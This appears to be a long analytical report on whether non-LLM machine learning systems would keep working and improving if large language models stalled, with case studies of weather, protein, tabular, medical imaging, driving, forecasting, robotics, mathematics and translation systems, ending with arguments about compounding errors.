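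The cyclone forecasting model learned from global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as good as other models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

Live forecasts are a harder test, and the evidence on them comes from outside Google. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures from a former branch chief of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better than every other publicly available model. At five days, it beat the NHC's official forecasts by up to 30%, but it only matched them on storm strength. A referee in the published peer reviews of *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting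 with AI* (2026) also checked live forecasts from a related Google model and found that it predicted storm strength better than existing models.

The 30% figure slightly overstates the model's advantage. NHC forecasters change their predictions gradually, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a forecast that jumps every six hours, and Lowry notes that they knowingly give up some accuracy for this. The Atlantic also provided little evidence. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only ten named storms there and one hurricane, Isaias, which struck Florida in October, after Lowry's figures end. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that Google's model predicted from the start that Isaias would head for the Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted a path towards Louisiana. Google's model did worse than the NHC's blended forecast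 on the storm's strength. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) says that AI weather models in general have "a persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength".

The National Hurricane Center has used AI models in its operations since late June 2025. In 2026 it added Google's model to some of the multi-model blends that its forecasters consult, as its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). People still write the official forecast, because an individual model's forecasts can change drastically between runs, and the models do not use live aircraft readings to judge a storm's current structure.

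None of these weather models contains an LLM. GraphCast doesn't even use attention, and its paper appeared in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the LLM boom can't have paid for it. The hurricane model has more in common with LLMs. It uses transformer layers, and Google makes 1,000 forecasts of each storm on up to 256 of the AI chips it also uses for Gemini.

Both models depend far more on traditional forecasting. Their main training data came from a European archive, which was produced by using a physics model to combine scattered observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. A physics-based system also prepares the snapshots from which each new forecast starts. The referee who checked the live forecasts mentioned the "current defunding" of parts of the public weather service. Such cuts could harm AI forecasts more directly than the failure of any chatbot company.

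### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

It begins by searching databases for similar proteins in other species and stacking their sequences in a grid, with one row for each protein and one column for each position in the chain. The grid contains clues about the protein's folded shape. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one amino acid bulkier may be harmless only if the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain.

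AlphaFold applies attention along the rows of this grid to find which positions in a protein are relevant to one another, and down the columns to find which related proteins are informative about a position. It keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, and when two columns change together, this alters the entry for those two positions. The network also makes the pairs consistent with one another, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. After 48 rounds of updates, another part of the network places every amino acid in three dimensions and gives each a confidence score.

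In an international blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error for a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method's was almost three. DeepMind and a European research institute have since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for proteins that change shape as they work. AlphaFold 3 extended the method to DNA, RNA and small molecules in 2024.

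AlphaFold has no weights from an LLM, but it shares methods with language models. Both use attention, and AlphaFold is trained partly by hiding some letters in a grid of protein sequences and making the network fill them in, a technique that Google had popularised with its language model BERT.

ESM-2, a protein "language model" that researchers at Meta released in 2022, is a transformer with up to 15 billion weights. It learned by filling in hidden amino acids in millions of protein sequences. ESMFold, a program built on ESM-2, predicts a protein's shape without searching for related proteins, which makes it much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average.

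Protein models such as ESM-2 are a borderline case. Their design and training closely resemble those of an early language model, but they learn from protein sequences instead of text. If developers of LLMs ran out of fresh text, ESM-2's successors could still learn from newly sequenced proteins. But they might suffer along with LLMs if filling in missing pieces turned out to be a poor way to learn how things work. ESM's history also shows that a project that doesn't use an LLM can lose resources to LLMs. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Meta had disbanded the ESM team as the company concentrated on commercial AI products. Some of the team's members founded a company to continue the research, and it raised $142 million the following year.

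### Tables of records

Much commercial machine learning works with tables. A bank may have a table with a row for each payment and columns for the amount, time and country, which it uses to estimate the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Lenders use similar tables to predict who will repay a loan, and shops use them to predict what they will sell.

The standard method is boosted decision trees, and XGBoost, released in 2014, is probably the best-known program for it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the previous ones.

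Suppose a shop sells an average of 20 umbrellas a day, with 50 on rainy days and 10 on dry days. The program first predicts 20 for every day, which is 30 too low for rainy days and 10 too high for dry days. The first tree separates rainy days from dry days and would add 30 or subtract 10. To avoid fitting chance patterns too closely, the program applies only a tenth of each correction, so its predictions become 23 and 19. It then builds a second tree to predict the remaining errors, and so on for hundreds of trees. Later trees may account for a stronger effect of rain on weekdays or higher sales near a festival.

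Boosted trees cope well with unrelated columns, such as ages and postcodes, and can pick up sudden thresholds. In a 2022 comparison on 45 datasets, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree-based methods still beat neural networks on typical tables with about 10,000 rows. The trees train in minutes on an ordinary processor. Unlike LLMs, they are not neural networks and don't need AI chips, so the end of LLMs would affect them less than any other system described here.

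TabPFN, developed by a group at the University of Freiburg, applies a transformer to the same problem. The group wrote a program that created about 100 million artificial tables from random rules of cause and effect. They hid some of the answers in each table and trained the transformer to predict them. A user gives the trained network a real table, in which some rows have answers and others don't, and the network fills in the missing answers in one pass without changing its weights. LLMs do something similar when they pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

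The version of TabPFN published in *Nature* in January 2025 took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of rival methods, including boosted trees, that the researchers had tuned for four hours. That result applied to tables of up to 10,000 rows. Later versions handle more, but a large bank has many millions of rows. TabPFN has no weights from an LLM, and its main training used no real data, so a shortage of text would not affect it. However, it depends heavily on methods that LLM developers also use, and improvements to the transformer would probably help both TabPFN and LLMs.

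Some payment companies are also moving toward transformers. Stripe announced in 2025 that it had trained one on tens of billions of payments to help detect fraud. Like ESM-2, the model treats data other than language as a sequence of tokens. As such models spread, fraud detection will share more methods with LLMs, even if it never uses an LLM.

### Medical images

Scan readers like the hospital's are the largest group of medical AI products. They take in an image as a grid of brightness values. In many products, a neural network finds edges and shapes by sliding small filters across the image. The output may be a probability that the patient has a disease, an outline around a suspicious area or a measurement.

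Some of these systems work well. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. But one good trial doesn't show that hundreds of other products work, and many of them have only been tested on old images from a single hospital.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. This list is closer to a complete count than any source available for the other four kinds of system. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 76% of them for radiology. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Because a new version of a product can get its own entry,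 the list covers only about 1,195 different devices. A quarter of the entries are for imaging machines, such as ultrasound and MRI scanners, that include AI for tasks such as removing noise from the picture. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, found that the most common use of AI in 1,016 earlier authorisations was to analyse images and take measurements from them.

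None of the AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the FDA appears to use an LLM. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) concluded in June that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports the same for September and explicitly mentions LLMs among the technologies not found in authorised devices.

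That zero is uncertain because the list has no column for the type of AI. Each entry gives only a date, a number, the names of the device and its maker, a medical specialty and a product code. The FDA finds devices mainly by searching documents for terms related to AI, and it warns that the list is incomplete. It has said it will explore ways to tag devices that use LLMs or other foundation models.

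Hospitals may also use LLMs that the list doesn't cover. US law doesn't count software for administrative support as a medical device, and it exempts some programs that advise doctors if the doctor can check their reasoning. An LLM that handles a clinic's appointments and billing could therefore be in daily use without FDA authorisation. So the list supports only the conclusion that authorised scan-reading software in the United States has so far not used LLMs.

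This may soon change. Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that in September the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray programs derived from a foundation model. Its makers trained it on a large number of chest X-rays, and a foundation model for images need not contain a language model. Software that writes reports, by contrast, has to produce text. In *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, Reuter (2026) describes a planned feature that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. A rival company also announced a breakthrough designation for its own report-drafting software, in the press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the regulator and a faster review, but doesn't allow it to sell the product. The rules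 are also unsettled, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices with generative AI.

Regulation protects existing products from changes in the rest of the industry. The FDA generally assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, so a maker needs permission in advance for significant changes. A scan reader that the FDA cleared in 2021 would work the same way whether LLMs improved, stalled or disappeared. The rules also delay any benefit it could get from better methods.

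### Driving

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has the strongest links to LLMs of the five. Its cars use cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a detailed map. Neural networks identify the objects around the car, predict where each will go and choose a path, which the car's controls turn into steering and braking. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

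Waymo used some of the same methods as LLMs before it used an LLM. MotionLM, a system its researchers published in 2023, divides the movements of cars and pedestrians into small steps and predicts them one after another, as an LLM predicts tokens. Because each road user's next step depends on everyone's previous steps, the system can predict, for example, that one car will give way to another.

In December 2025 Waymo described a newer design in which two parts process the car's surroundings. The fast part combines data from all the sensors and handles most situations. The slower part is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, and is meant for rare scenes that require general knowledge. Waymo made it with Gemini and trained it further on driving. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning and the lane next to it may be clear, but another route would be wiser. A third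 network combines the results of both parts, predicts how other road users will move and proposes a path.

This is direct dependence on an LLM, although it is hard to say how much the networks in Waymo's cars depend on it. Waymo trains large networks, then trains smaller ones to imitate them, and the smaller ones run in the car. A small network can learn from a large one's outputs without containing any of its weights.

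In February 2026 Waymo also introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind video model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces artificial camera and lidar data for events that are too rare or dangerous to capture on real roads, such as a tornado or an elephant in the street. Engineers can describe a scene in words, but the model mainly predicts what the sensors would record.

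Waymo's system could drive before it included a language model. The company opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini. It added the language model later, presumably because unusual situations were among the hardest problems left. Self-driving cars are a standard example of a narrow system, so Waymo also shows that a narrow system can come to depend on a general one.

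### What would keep running

| System | Made from an LLM? | Methods in common | Resources in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | No | Neural network training | AI chips |
| WeatherNext Cyclones | No | Transformer layers | AI chips, Google's budget |
| AlphaFold | No | Attention, filling in hidden letters | AI chips, Google's budget |
| Boosted trees | No | Almost none | Very few |
| TabPFN | No | Transformer, learning from examples in the input | AI chips |
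| Scan readers on the FDA list | Apparently none | Neural network training, sometimes transformers | AI chips for training |
| Waymo | Partly | Transformers, step-by-step prediction | AI chips, Alphabet's budget |

If every LLM stopped working tonight, nearly all of these systems would still run tomorrow. The NHC would still get its hurricane forecasts, as long as weather agencies kept supplying their data. Google has published the weights of WeatherNext Cyclones, so another organisation with suitable chips could run it. Banks would keep blocking stolen cards, and the scan reader would keep marking tumours. Waymo might have to retrain or restrict its cars, depending on how much they rely on the part made with Gemini. A stall would be much milder than this, and all seven systems would keep running.

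It is much harder to tell from such a list whether the systems would keep improving. AlphaFold 2, XGBoost and GraphCast all date from before the LLM boom, so these fields were able to make large advances without it. But the step from GraphCast to today's hurricane model took place between 2022 and 2026, when LLMs were driving demand for AI chips and, later, writing much of the industry's code, so we can't know how much of that improvement depended on them. Famous systems at rich companies may also be a poor guide to products from small companies that rely on outside investors.

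A list of parts does not show whether two systems share a limit, or how much each part contributes. Waymo's cars could probably drive without the component made with Gemini, but only a comparison of the cars with and without it would show how many more mistakes they would make.

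## Tests that compare systems with and without a language model

Researchers measure what a component contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged. If a forecasting program does just as well after its developers remove the LLM, its performance did not depend on the LLM. When a specialist system and a general LLM are separate products, researchers can instead test both on the same problems. These comparisons show whether LLMs can replace specialist systems, but they are poor tests of how machine learning would do without LLMs, because many specialist systems also contain a language model.

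### Forecasting with the language model taken out

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the electricity a city uses each hour. Around 2023, researchers began using LLMs trained on text to forecast time series, hoping that a model good at continuing sentences would also be good at continuing a series of measurements. Their programs cut the series into short segments and convert each segment into a list of numbers, the same length as the list the LLM uses to represent a word. The LLM processes these lists as if they were words in a sentence, and a small final layer turns its output into a forecast.

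Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested three of these programs: Time-LLM, which uses the language model LLaMA, and CALF and OneFitsAll, which use GPT-2. They built three LLM-free versions of each. One sent the stretches straight to the final layer, one replaced the LLM with a single attention layer, and one replaced it with a single transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network. Thirteen datasets and two measures of error gave 26 comparisons for each program. An LLM-free version had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

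These counts make the LLMs look worse than they were, because each original program had to beat three other versions to come first. If all four versions were equally good, the original would come first in about a quarter of the comparisons, or six or seven out of 26. OneFitsAll came first in seven, so its LLM probably made no difference. Only Time-LLM, which came first in none, seems to have been clearly worse off with its LLM.

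An LLM that does not improve accuracy still makes a program larger and slower. CALF has 180 million weights with its LLM and 8 million without, and some of the simpler versions ran up to a thousand times faster. Tan and colleagues also replaced the LLM's learned weights with random ones, which had no effect on accuracy. The LLMs did not help even when the programs had only a tenth of the training data, although prior knowledge should be most useful when data are scarce.

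Each program in these tests learned from one dataset and then forecast more of it. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, objected that this gives an LLM little chance to use what it has learned elsewhere. They trained forecasters on a collection of 55 datasets with 8 billion observations, then tested them on ten of those datasets and on seven new ones. For each of two ways of connecting an LLM to the numbers, they compared GPT-2 with its learned weights, GPT-2 with random weights, and no LLM. The version with learned weights had the lowest error in 24 of 34 tests. If the three versions were equally good, each would win about 11.

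The LLM helped most when the patterns in the data changed over time. On unseen stock market data, the average squared error was 0.735 with the LLM and 1.854 without it. On road traffic data, which follow much the same pattern every week, removing the LLM reduced the error from 0.401 to 0.377.

Beating an LLM with random weights shows very little when those weights are frozen, as they were for one of the ways Qiu and colleagues connected the LLM. Such a network can do little except scramble its input, and it did worse than no LLM on all 17 datasets. The fair comparison is with the version without an LLM, which the trained LLM beat on 12 of the 17. The forecasters also received a written description of each dataset and were noticeably less accurate without it. Some of the LLM's advantage therefore came from information that an ordinary forecaster can't use.

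In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) found a different advantage, faster training. They trained two copies of a small Qwen model to forecast time series, one starting from its language weights and the other from random weights. The random copy needed 6.8 times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. Their explanation is that text, like a time series, contains repetition, trends and connections over long distances, so a model trained on text already has ways to represent them.

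The researchers ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages through the language model and used a simple formula to convert its internal numbers at each word into a point on a curve. The closest matches to these curves included 686 of 10,000 real time series, compared with only 54 when the model had random weights. The researchers had fitted the formula to produce such resemblances, but the model with random weights had the same advantage and still matched far fewer series.

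Starting from a language model helps less when a team has plenty of time series to train on, and the leading forecasters come from such teams. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares models built for time series. Google's TimesFM 3.0 came first in at least five of eight categories in every group of tests. Amazon's Chronos-2, described in *Chronos-2* (2025), led a year earlier, and one version of it was trained only on artificial series. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer with a good training procedure can match the leading models. Like TabPFN, these forecasters share methods with LLMs but don't need text.

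*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence from ablations mixed. It warns that removing the LLM while also changing the preprocessing or the amount of tuning tests a different system, and it recommends comparisons with purpose-built numerical forecasters. Qiu and colleagues beat Chronos on all seven unseen datasets, but they compared against its 2024 version.

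They also replaced GPT-2, released in 2019, with the much stronger Qwen-3, and the forecasts did not consistently improve. So even the forecasting models that benefit from an LLM have gained little from the last several years of progress in LLMs, and would probably lose little if that progress stopped.

### How a robot turns a sentence into a movement

It is harder to argue that LLMs are dispensable in robotics, because many of the best-known robot programs start from one. Developers take a vision-language model, which combines an LLM with a network that processes images, and train it further to control a robot. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

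Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) established the approach. The robot's camera takes a picture, and the image network converts each patch into a list of numbers like those the LLM uses for words. The instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", follows as ordinary text. The model then predicts the next tokens, as any LLM does, but here the tokens stand for movements. Suppose one token controls how far the hand moves sideways, from 5 centimetres left to 5 centimetres right, and the developers divide that range into 256 steps. Token 192 would then mean about 2.5 centimetres to the right. Other tokens control the gripper, the hand's rotation and its movement in the other directions. The robot makes the movement, and the process repeats with a new picture.

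The model learns which movements to predict from demonstrations, many of which people record by steering a robot by hand or remote control. OpenVLA, an open model built on Llama 2, learned from 970,000 demonstrations, according to the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026).

Writing movements as tokens is slow and makes them jerky, so many newer models have a separate part for movement. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes π0, from Physical Intelligence, as a vision-language model with an "action expert" attached. The action expert starts with random movements and refines them over several rounds into a smooth sequence, using what the vision-language model has extracted from the picture and the instruction. The vision-language model has about 3 billion weights and the action expert about 300 million, while the largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion.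 Developers have been moving to smaller language models mainly because a robot has to react quickly.

### What robots gain from pretraining

RT-2's developers trained a network with 5 billion weights on robot data alone, and it succeeded in about 9% of tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The same network succeeded in about 42% when training started from a pretrained vision-language model.

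Newer tests support the same conclusion. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attached the same small movement module to many vision-language models and trained each on the same demonstrations. In Calvin, a simulation in which a robot arm attempts five tasks in a row, a policy built on Qwen2.5-VL completed 3.86 tasks on average, compared with 1.38 for the same network trained from scratch. In another simulation, the success rates were 48% and 15.75%, respectively.

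Training from scratch removes what a vision-language model learned from pictures as well as what it learned from text, so this comparison doesn't show that robots need language. The same experiments suggest that the pictures matter more. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers froze the image network during robot training, and much less when they froze the language part. A model's scores on general tests of vision and language also poorly predicted how well it would control a robot. In some environments, Kosmos-2, an older and weaker model, beat Qwen2.5-VL.

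Robot benchmarks may also make language look less useful than it is. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a VLA trained without seeing any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that could read them. If a scene contains one bottle and one open cupboard, a robot can guess what to do from the picture. In a real kitchen, the same scene could call for many different actions, so a robot that ignored the instruction would often choose the wrong one.

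Tests on physical robots are rarer. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compared three vision-language models inside the same robot program, and the larger models were not consistently better. Only the robot using PaliGemma2, the oldest of the three, ever folded a shirt. As in forecasting, a better language model does not reliably make a better product. Current robot programs need some vision-language model, but apparently not the newest, so a stall in LLM progress would harm them much less than losing access to the existing models.

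The main alternative starts from a model that generates video. Developers call the result a world-action model, because it predicts how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the reasoning is that a vision-language model can recognize objects but learns about physics only from robot demonstrations, while a video model has learned how things move but can't reason in words.

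*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* reports that on real robots DreamZero, a robot program built on a video model, generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading VLAs. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the lighting, layout, camera noise and wording in two simulations. The best video-based programs still succeeded in 74.2% of attempts in one simulation and 82.2% in the other. The VLA π0.5 did about as well on some tasks, but only after much more varied training.

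Differences in training make this comparison hard to interpret. One of the video-based programs had learned from 16,000 hours of robot data, while another was trained on video and then directly on 185 demonstrations of the tasks. The video-based programs were also at least 4.8 times slower than π0.5 at each step. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports that DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, whereas traditional robot controllers run at about fifty.

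In *GroundingPI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) controlled the conditions more tightly by giving every system the same movement module, demonstrations and training budget, and changing only the pretrained model. On four tests with unfamiliar scenes or objects, neither of the two video models finished in the top two. The researchers' own model, which they had trained to locate objects precisely, won all four. In the hardest test, it succeeded in 17.6% of attempts and the runner-up in 14.1%, so none of these robots was ready for unfamiliar surroundings.

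The set-up may have put the video models at a disadvantage. Each pretrained model processed the scene only once before the movement module took over, while some video-based programs work by predicting several future frames. But if the result holds up, precise information about an object's location may help a robot more than fluent language or realistic video.

Every robot tested in these experiments has learned something from text. Video generators also take written instructions, which they process with a network trained on text. In Cosmos-Predict2.5, one of the two video models that Yu and colleagues tested, that network is a vision-language model. The winning model emphasizes vision but also contains a Qwen language model with 4 billion weights.

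### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives top school students from around the world six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the problems. They scored 28 points, which is silver-medal level and one point short of gold.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies its rules until it reaches the desired conclusion or runs out of new facts. For example, if two sides of a triangle are equal, it adds the fact that two of the angles are equal. Many Olympiad problems can't be solved this way without drawing something extra, such as the midpoint of a line. If the engine runs out of new facts before reaching the conclusion, the language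 model suggests an addition to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

The first AlphaGeometry was tested with and without its language model on 30 past Olympiad problems. Its deduction engine solved 14 alone and 25 with the model's help. Although called a language model, it was a transformer trained on 100 million artificial geometry proofs, not on human language. When the researchers used GPT-4 in its place, the system solved only 15. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues added Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, to a similar engine and solved 21 of the 30 on a laptop without a neural network.

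AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean keeps a list of goals, the statements that still need proof. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible step is to treat even and odd n separately, which replaces the goal with two easier ones. AlphaProof's neural network proposes steps and estimates how much of the proof would remain after each one, and a search program explores the most promising steps. When no goals are left, the proof is complete and correct.

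AlphaProof learned through reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind's earlier programs had learned chess and Go, by training on each proof it found. It needed far more practice problems than people had written in Lean, so a Gemini model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof also generated variations and practised on them, which took up to three days, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

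AlphaProof was a specialized system that relied on LLMs. Its network was first trained on mathematical text and computer code, and most of its practice problems came from Gemini.

A year later, general models overtook it. At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. Google had, however, given its model some specialised preparation by training it on a selection of good solutions to mathematical problems. Specialised systems also kept improving, and the start-up Harmonic reached gold level the same year with one that writes its proofs in Lean.

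General models have since gone far beyond school competitions. GPT-6 Astra, which nearly cleared FrontierMath's hardest tier, can also fill in a tax return, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model also set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls the hypothesis the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and that the next day a group of independent mathematicians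 announced that several checking programs had confirmed every step. General models have taken over the search for proofs, but they still use Lean, the same checking language as AlphaProof.

Famous proofs don't show how often the models fail, so Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had $300 of computing per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Solving two such problems for about $20,000 is remarkable by any earlier standard, but the other 66 were still out of reach at that price. The test included no system like AlphaProof, so we can't tell from it whether a specialist system with the same budget would do better.

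### Translation, finance and sorting texts

For years the best translation systems were transformers trained only to translate. General LLMs have now caught up with them in widely used languages. In the Conference on Machine Translation's 2024 competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs. In the 2025 competition, human judges put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for most of the pairs they assessed.

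Specialized translation systems still compete, but they are now often LLMs themselves. Tencent's Hunyuan-MT, which came first by automatic scores in 30 of 31 language pairs in 2025, is a small LLM trained further on translation. Older systems kept their advantage longer in rare languages. In 2023 Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on about 200 languages, and it did worse than NLLB, a dedicated translation model from Meta, on 84% of them. Several generations of LLMs have come out since, and the gap has probably narrowed.

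Finance shows the risk of specialising too early. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, an LLM with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on text that was about half financial. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, which had no special financial training, on the same kinds of task. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 69% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT did slightly better at finding the names of people and companies in financial documents, scoring 61 to GPT-4's 57. But an older statistical method that used no neural network and had learned from similar documents scored 83.

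Finding names is similar to text classification, in which a program assigns each text to a category, such as a complaint or a request for a refund. Small models have long done well at this. Martin Bucher and Marco Martini (2024) trained small models on labelled examples of news, tweets and political speeches, and these outperformed GPT-4 and Claude Opus, which had received only instructions. Labelled examples teach a model more about a company's own categories than a short description does. Today's LLMs are much stronger than those of 2024, so the small models' advantage may have shrunk, but they are still far cheaper for a company that sorts millions of messages a day.

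Most of these small models were derived from BERT, so they also depended on pretraining with text, but pretrained models of this kind were available in 2019 and anyone can still download them.

The best recent evidence that a small specialist model can beat a leading general one comes from image tests. Across 34 tests of locating objects, text and buttons in pictures, a 4-billion-weight specialist from Yu and colleagues averaged 73.7%, against 71.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The specialist was much better at reading scanned receipts (72% against 54%), while GPT-6 Astra was better at pointing to objects in very crowded scenes. A two-point lead on tests that the specialist's developers chose is far from decisive. But GPT-6 Astra is much larger, and it answers too slowly for a robot or a receipt scanner.

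### Which tasks language models take over

LLMs have advanced furthest on problems that can be written as text or code and whose answers a computer can check. Both conditions help with training, because LLMs handle text best and automatic checks let developers reward correct answers millions of times without paying anyone to grade them. Mathematics in Lean meets both conditions. Translation has no such check, since a sentence can have many good translations, but the web contains so many texts in more than one language that LLMs learned much of the skill in pretraining.

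Pretraining on language adds least where the useful information seldom appears in writing. People rarely describe how tightly to hold a shirt while folding it, and a page of text about electricity demand is a poor substitute for ten years of hourly readings. Weather and protein models, which learn from their own large datasets, are further examples. Tasks with few examples of their own fall in between. Even pretraining on loosely related data helps with these, as it did for the forecasters facing an unfamiliar market.

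A stall would therefore affect some fields much more than others. In mathematics and translation, progress now mostly comes from better LLMs, and researchers would notice a stall at once. Robot makers and forecasters who use an LLM mostly use a small one, often several years old, whose weights they can keep. For them, the next improvement is more likely to come from better demonstrations, better vision or more data.

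## Arguments over whether language models' limits are shared by other neural networks

If LLMs stalled, the cause would largely determine which other systems stalled with them. Critics have proposed several causes, from how LLMs write to how all neural networks learn. For each one, we need to know whether it really limits LLMs and whether it would also stop networks that have nothing to do with language. Most of these arguments predate the models of 2026, so we can now check some of their claims.

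### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun's best-known argument is that errors accumulate in LLMs' answers because the models produce one token at a time and feed each one back in as input for the next. Suppose each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the answer never recovers. An answer of *n* tokens is then right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.01, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Under these assumptions, better training only postpones the problem. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the length at which half of all answers have gone wrong from about 70 tokens to about 700.

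The algebra is correct, but it needs strong assumptions. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the error rate must also stay constant and the model must never recover from an error.

If errors come in clumps, the formula underestimates how many answers are free of errors. Suppose a model makes one error per 100 tokens on average, but always ten at a time. It then makes one clump per 1,000 tokens, and about 90% of its 100-token answers contain no errors.

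Some tokens also matter more than others. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If errors occur only in those tokens, and in 1% of them, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 40% of the time. But this only slows the decay, and at 10,000 tokens the figure falls to about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text, but they have not measured whether it does.

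Errors can also make further errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Almost every model got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best was right less than half the time. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made, and larger models were no better at resisting this. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula in which the risk of error grows by a fixed percentage at each step. A 1% risk that grew by 5% per step would reach 2.5% by the twentieth step.

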